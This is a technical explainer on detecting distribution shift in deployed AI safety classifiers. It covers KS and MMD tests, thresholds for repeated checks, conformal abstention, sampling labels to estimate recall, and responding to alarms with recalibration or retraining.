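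## Detecting shift after deployment

A classifier that passed every test before launch can still receive inputs with a new subject or style in its first month of use. Labels usually arrive too late to reveal the problem, if they arrive at all, so *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) restricts most monitoring to information that needs no labels. Average confidence is a poor guide because a classifier head can be wrong with high confidence. The operator can instead compare recent scores and embeddings with a reference sample from a period when the classifier worked well. This comparison can reveal a change but not whether it does any harm, a distinction that *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) also draws.

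### Comparing scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures how far two sets of scores differ. For every possible cut-off *c*, one computes the share of reference scores at or below *c* and the share of recent scores at or below *c*. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares:

$$D=\max_c\,\big|F_{\text{recent}}(c)-F_{\text{ref}}(c)\big|$$

Suppose 10% of 100 reference scores are above 0.4, but 30% of the last 100 scores are. The difference at that cut-off is 0.20, so *D* is at least 0.20. The usual 5% limit for two samples of 100 is 1.358 × √(2/100), or about 0.19, so the test would detect a change.

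Many safety scores are almost exactly 0, and the program has to count tied scores the same way in both samples. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, corrected an error in counting ties that had inflated the statistic *D*. A simple way to check the program is to compare two identical samples, which should give a *D* of exactly 0.

The statistic can barely detect changes in the share of harmful requests when that share is small. If the share triples from 0.1% to 0.3% and nothing else changes, the expected fraction of scores below any cut-off changes by at most 0.002, which is far smaller than the random variation in a window of 100 scores.

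### Comparing embeddings

A new subject may move the embeddings in directions that a linear head ignores, which leaves the scores as they were, so an operator may want to monitor the embeddings too. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar{k}(\text{ref},\text{ref})+\bar{k}(\text{recent},\text{recent})-2\,\bar{k}(\text{ref},\text{recent})$$

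Here *k* is a similarity that equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones, commonly

$$k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

If the average similarity is 0.60 within each sample and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. If the samples come from the same distribution, MMD² should be close to 0. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A common rule, described in *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), is to set σ to the median distance between all pairs of vectors.

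To set a threshold for a single comparison, the operator can pool the two samples, split the pool at random 1,000 times and compute MMD² for each split. An MMD² between the original samples that exceeds 95% of these values indicates a shift at the 5% significance level.

MMD can detect changes that don't affect the classifier's scores, but it also reacts to harmless new topics. In one of Leong's tests, it detected all 120 shifted streams, although the program examined only windows made up entirely of shifted texts. On 30 windows without a shift, its false alarm rate was 0% to 10%, depending on the classifier. Embedding monitors are not always more sensitive than score monitors. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways to detect shift and got the best results by first reducing the data's dimensionality with a pretrained classifier.

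### Thresholds for repeated checks

The 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single comparison, but a monitor repeats the comparison as requests arrive. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Checks on overlapping windows aren't independent, because the windows share most of their scores. The formula is therefore not exact for them, but the risk still grows with time.

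Simulation can account for both the repetition and the overlap. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts without shift, recorded the largest *D* in each stream and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. About 3% of similar streams should then raise a false alarm. In one test on DeBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder, the threshold was 0.292, so the *D* of 0.20 in the example above would not have raised an alarm.

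A larger reference sample permits a lower threshold because it contains less random variation. With 500 reference scores instead of 100, the simulated threshold fell to 0.187. When shifted texts gradually grew to 30% of the traffic, the monitor detected the change in 10 of 10 streams, compared with 4 of 10 when it used 100 scores. Collecting more reference scores takes little effort, since they need no labels beyond a check that the period was normal.

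Fifty simulated streams is a small number for setting the threshold, which then depends on only the two or three highest maxima. Leong's streams were also short, with at most 500 prompts each. A service that receives a million requests a day processes 2,000 stretches of that length, so a false-alarm rate of 3% per stretch would mean about 60 false alarms a day. The operator can reduce that number by simulating longer streams, monitoring a random sample of the traffic, or both.

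The target can also be an average time between false alarms. *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (2025) gives MMD thresholds that meet this target, and other thresholds that limit the overall probability of a false alarm. In *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) use simulation to set thresholds that change over time, so that a false alarm is equally likely at every check. If a monitor runs every hour and the operator accepts an average of one false alarm every 30 days, the probability of a false alarm at each check is 1 in 720.

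A betting test takes a different approach. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on whether each new score *s*ₜ will be above or below the usual mean μ₀:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\,\big(1+\lambda_t(s_t-\mu_0)\big)$$

The bet λₜ may depend only on earlier scores and must be small enough that the money never becomes negative. If the expected score is still μ₀, the bets are fair, and the money *W* has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. This guarantee requires knowing the true mean. In Leong's simulations of 500 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% with a known mean but up to 4.5% with a mean estimated from 500 scores. With the same reference scores, the betting test took an average of 35.7 requests to detect abrupt shifts, compared with 27.5 for the KS monitor.

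### A test on four safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment tested the KS monitor on four fine-tuned models: the encoders DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and the much larger guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The monitor needs only scores, so it would also work with a small head on a frozen encoder, though none of the four models has that design. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 texts from one of five shifted sources. The experiment covered 800 combinations of model, source, random seed and window size, with 20 seeds and windows of 100 and 200 scores.

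The table shows the average number of requests between the shift and the alarm. The last column gives the share of runs with a false alarm on a separate stream with no shift.

| Classifier | Rewritten prompts | Singlish | Long contexts | Jailbreak collections | Automated attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
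| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

Leong counted a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on the separate stream. The monitor met this "control-validated" standard in 694 of the 800 combinations, or 86.8%. The mean delay was 39.7 requests with a window of 100. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every shifted stream, so the other 106 combinations failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the separate stream. The delays differ enough between classifiers that an operator should calibrate and test the monitor on the classifier in use.

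The short delays depend on how abrupt the change was. If every new text scores above every reference score, *n* new texts in a window of 100 raise *D* to about *n*/100, so *D* reaches a threshold of 0.29 after about 29 new texts. If only 10% of the traffic changes, *D* rises by about 0.10 at most, apart from chance variation, and may never reach the threshold. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, shifted texts had to make up 20% of the traffic before the KS monitor detected them in at least 80% of streams.

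CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of just 4% in the same simulation, after about 930 requests. But its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two.

The study does not show that the monitor detects a loss of accuracy. Its reference prompts were harmless and its shifted texts mostly harmful, so the scores would change greatly if the classifier labelled every text correctly and hardly at all if it mistook all the harmful texts for harmless ones. In a smaller test with 22 harmful prompts, DeBERTa scored 18 of them near zero, and its monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

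Some shifted texts also differed from what was intended. In a sample of the rewritten prompts, about 14–20% were refusals from the model asked to rewrite them. A length limit cut 200 of the 300 long texts down to their harmless context, so the long-context results mainly show that the monitor can detect that context.

Varied but harmless traffic can also trigger the monitor. Leong mixed ordinary prompts with creative writing, code, conversations and questions to an assistant, and kept only those that DeBERTa scored as safe. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, with creative writing contributing most. After Leong recalibrated the threshold on representative traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%. An operator's no-shift streams should therefore include traffic from weekends, school terms and every regular source of requests.

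For long deployments, Leong recommends regularly updating the reference sample with recent traffic. This prevents alarms about slow, harmless change, but it can also hide slow, harmful change. Keeping the original sample and occasionally comparing new traffic with it guards against this.

### Estimating errors without labels

An operator can get closer to measuring accuracy by estimating which decisions are wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) trains two probes on a safety classifier's hidden states, using examples labelled under the operator's own policy. One probe estimates the probability that a "safe" decision is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" decisions. A monitor raises an alarm if likely errors of either type stay more frequent than usual.

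Separating passed requests from blocked ones matters because harmful requests that the classifier misses are among those it passes, and the number it blocks may not change.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with ten harm categories they had left out of the probes' training. After 2,000 ordinary items, the share of traffic from one new category rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By then, about 420 items from the new category would have passed through the system.

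*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) also replaces true errors with estimated ones and calibrates the alarm threshold to limit false alarms even when the estimates are imperfect. The probes are trained on earlier traffic and use the same hidden states as the classifier, so both may still miss a kind of harm that those states barely represent. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that their monitor can miss changes that leave the number of likely errors the same.

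### Conformal sets and abstention

When a shift makes individual decisions unreliable, the system can use conformal prediction to choose which uncertain cases to send to a person. For each text in a labelled calibration set, the operator computes 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, then finds a value *q* that about 90% of the results don't exceed. The prediction set for a new text contains every label for which 1 minus its probability is at most *q*.

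Suppose *q* is 0.7. A text with a 0.9 probability of harm gets only the label "harmful", because "harmless" has a value of 0.9, which is above *q*. A text with a probability of 0.5 gets both labels. If *q* were 0.4, that text would get neither. The system abstains whenever a text gets both labels or neither.

If new texts come from the same distribution as the calibration texts, the prediction set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. This share, called coverage, is an average over all traffic, so it is a weak guarantee for harmful texts when they are rare. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, the sets could omit the correct label for all of them and still have 99.9% coverage. A safety filter therefore needs a separate calibration for harmful texts.

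Shift removes the guarantee. In Leong's tests, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5% on rewritten harmful prompts. A standard remedy is to give calibration texts more weight if they resemble the new traffic. The weight is the density ratio

$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

so a kind of text that has become three times as common gets a weight of 3. This remedy assumes that texts of the same kind keep the same labels. Since nobody knows the two densities, Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. With samples of equal size, its odds estimate the ratio, and a text with a 75% probability of being new gets a weight of 3. Leong limited all weights to between 0.1 and 10.

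The reweighting failed for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The logistic regression separated old and new texts perfectly and gave every calibration text almost no chance of being new, so every calibration text got the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the method hardly changed *q*, and its output showed no sign of the failure.

Perfect separation is weak evidence of shift when the embeddings have more dimensions than there are texts. Leong had 300 calibration texts and embeddings with between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. At that size, a linear classifier can usually separate a few hundred texts even when the labels "old" and "new" are random. When Leong tried this with Text-Moderation, the logistic regression was 94% accurate on its training texts, but its AUC on other texts was 0.53, close to chance. The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation,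 because DeBERTa's embeddings also have 768 dimensions and its weights did not collapse.

Leong then reduced the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. With 32 dimensions, coverage on the jailbreak collections rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both models at 128. Leong did not measure the recovery on other shifts.

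Reweighting raises coverage by raising *q*, which adds labels to the sets. This may produce many texts with two labels that would need review, but Leong did not measure how many. The calibration texts were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, and density ratios are not designed to correct that kind of change.

An operator can check for collapse by computing the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}$$

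The effective sample size was 300 for the collapsed classifiers, which is its value when all 300 weights are equal. After PCA it was about 20 for Llama Guard, so the new *q* was based on the equivalent of only about 20 texts. A value near the maximum is fine if traffic has not changed, but suspicious after an alarm. The logistic regression's AUC on held-out texts helps to distinguish real differences from accidental ones.

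### What labels add

Labels measure what the other signals can only suggest. If a classifier is right on 80 of 100 randomly chosen requests, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}\approx0.08$$

or about 8 percentage points. A hundred labels are thus enough to notice a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80%.

Small random samples of requests aren't enough to measure recall (TPR) when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 1,000 random requests contain one harmful request on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Labelling only the flagged requests can't measure recall either, because it reveals false alarms but no misses.

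Sampling by score makes better use of the labels. In the earlier example of a million requests and 10,890 flags, the operator would divide the traffic into three score ranges, label a random sample from each, and scale up the results.

| Score range | Requests | Labelled | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 500 | 41 | 893 |
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 80 |
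| All lower scores | 949,110 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each harmful request found in the middle range counts as 40 harmful requests in the estimate, which gives an estimated recall of 893 / 973, or 92%. But finding no harm among 1,000 low-scoring requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, there would be about 2,850 more missed requests, and recall would be about 23%. Sampling by score finds near misses efficiently, but harmful texts with very low scores remain hard to find.

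Planted test items partly address this problem. The operator regularly sends known harmful texts through the same system and records how many it flags. If it catches 180 of 200, recall on these texts is 90%, with a margin of about 4 points. The items also reveal technical faults, such as a new length limit that cuts off the end of each message. They can't reveal misses on subjects they don't cover, so the operator should add new cases from user reports and investigations. The operator should also keep all planted items out of training data and traffic statistics.

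### From an alarm to a repair

Suppose a chatbot becomes popular with crime novelists, and both monitors raise an alarm. The operator can first re-encode stored texts and compare the new vectors with the saved ones. If they differ, someone has changed the model or its settings, and the checks for a model update apply. If they match, the traffic has changed, and the operator can then label a random sample of recent requests, plus extra requests that scored near the threshold.

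Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, base the response on an upper limit for the current error rate:

$$U=\text{error rate in the labelled sample}+\text{margin}$$

If *U*, the upper bound on the error rate, is below the highest rate the operator will accept, the system keeps running and may make simple corrections such as recalibration. If *U* is above that limit, the system hands decisions to people and prepares a rollback or retraining. The margin of error included in *U* shrinks with more labels. For one check at 95% confidence, a standard formula gives a margin of 12 percentage points with 100 labels and 4 points with 1,000. Repeated checks need a somewhat wider margin. This method kept violations of the limit close to zero on two image datasets and a synthetic stream, but the tests included no safety classifier. A safety filter needs separate limits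 for harmful and harmless requests, because if only 0.1% of requests are harmful, a filter that flags nothing has an overall error rate of only 0.1%.

The operator can find the source of the shift by training a small classifier to separate reference texts from recent ones, then reading the texts it rates as most typical of the new traffic. In this example, those would be the crime fiction. Rabanser and colleagues found that classifiers of this kind tend to help people understand a shift and judge whether it is harmful. Running the alarm separately for each language, customer and app version may locate the source even faster.

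The repair depends on the type of shift. If only the share of harmful requests has changed, which *MAGDiff* (2023) calls label shift, rescaling the odds can correct the classifier's probabilities. In covariate shift, the mix of texts changes but each text keeps its label. The novelists' requests are an example if the policy already permits fiction, and the filter may then need a new threshold or new training examples.

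Until the cause is clear, the operator can send more requests to reviewers without blocking more of them. Review capacity limits this, since an extra 1% of a million daily requests is 10,000 cases a day. It is usually better to increase review only for the affected subject or customer. If delay could lead to serious harm, the extra review should start before labelling is complete.

The labels can then be used to decide whether to recalibrate or refit, with the same test as after a model update. In this case, a refit also needs labelled texts from the new source. Automatic retraining on the filter's own decisions would train the new head to repeat the old one's mistakes.

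Sandoval and Topcu tested a similar sequence on their error-estimating probes. After an alarm, they labelled recent items, updated the probes and accepted the update only if recall and false alarms stayed within set limits of their earlier values. This worked in 79 of 100 simulated shifts within a fixed label budget, and in 87 when they allowed as many labels as the data could supply. They reserved fine-tuning the classifier itself for the remaining shifts. After each accepted repair, they also recalibrated the monitor on the new mix of traffic, because the old reference would keep triggering alarms for a shift they had already handled.
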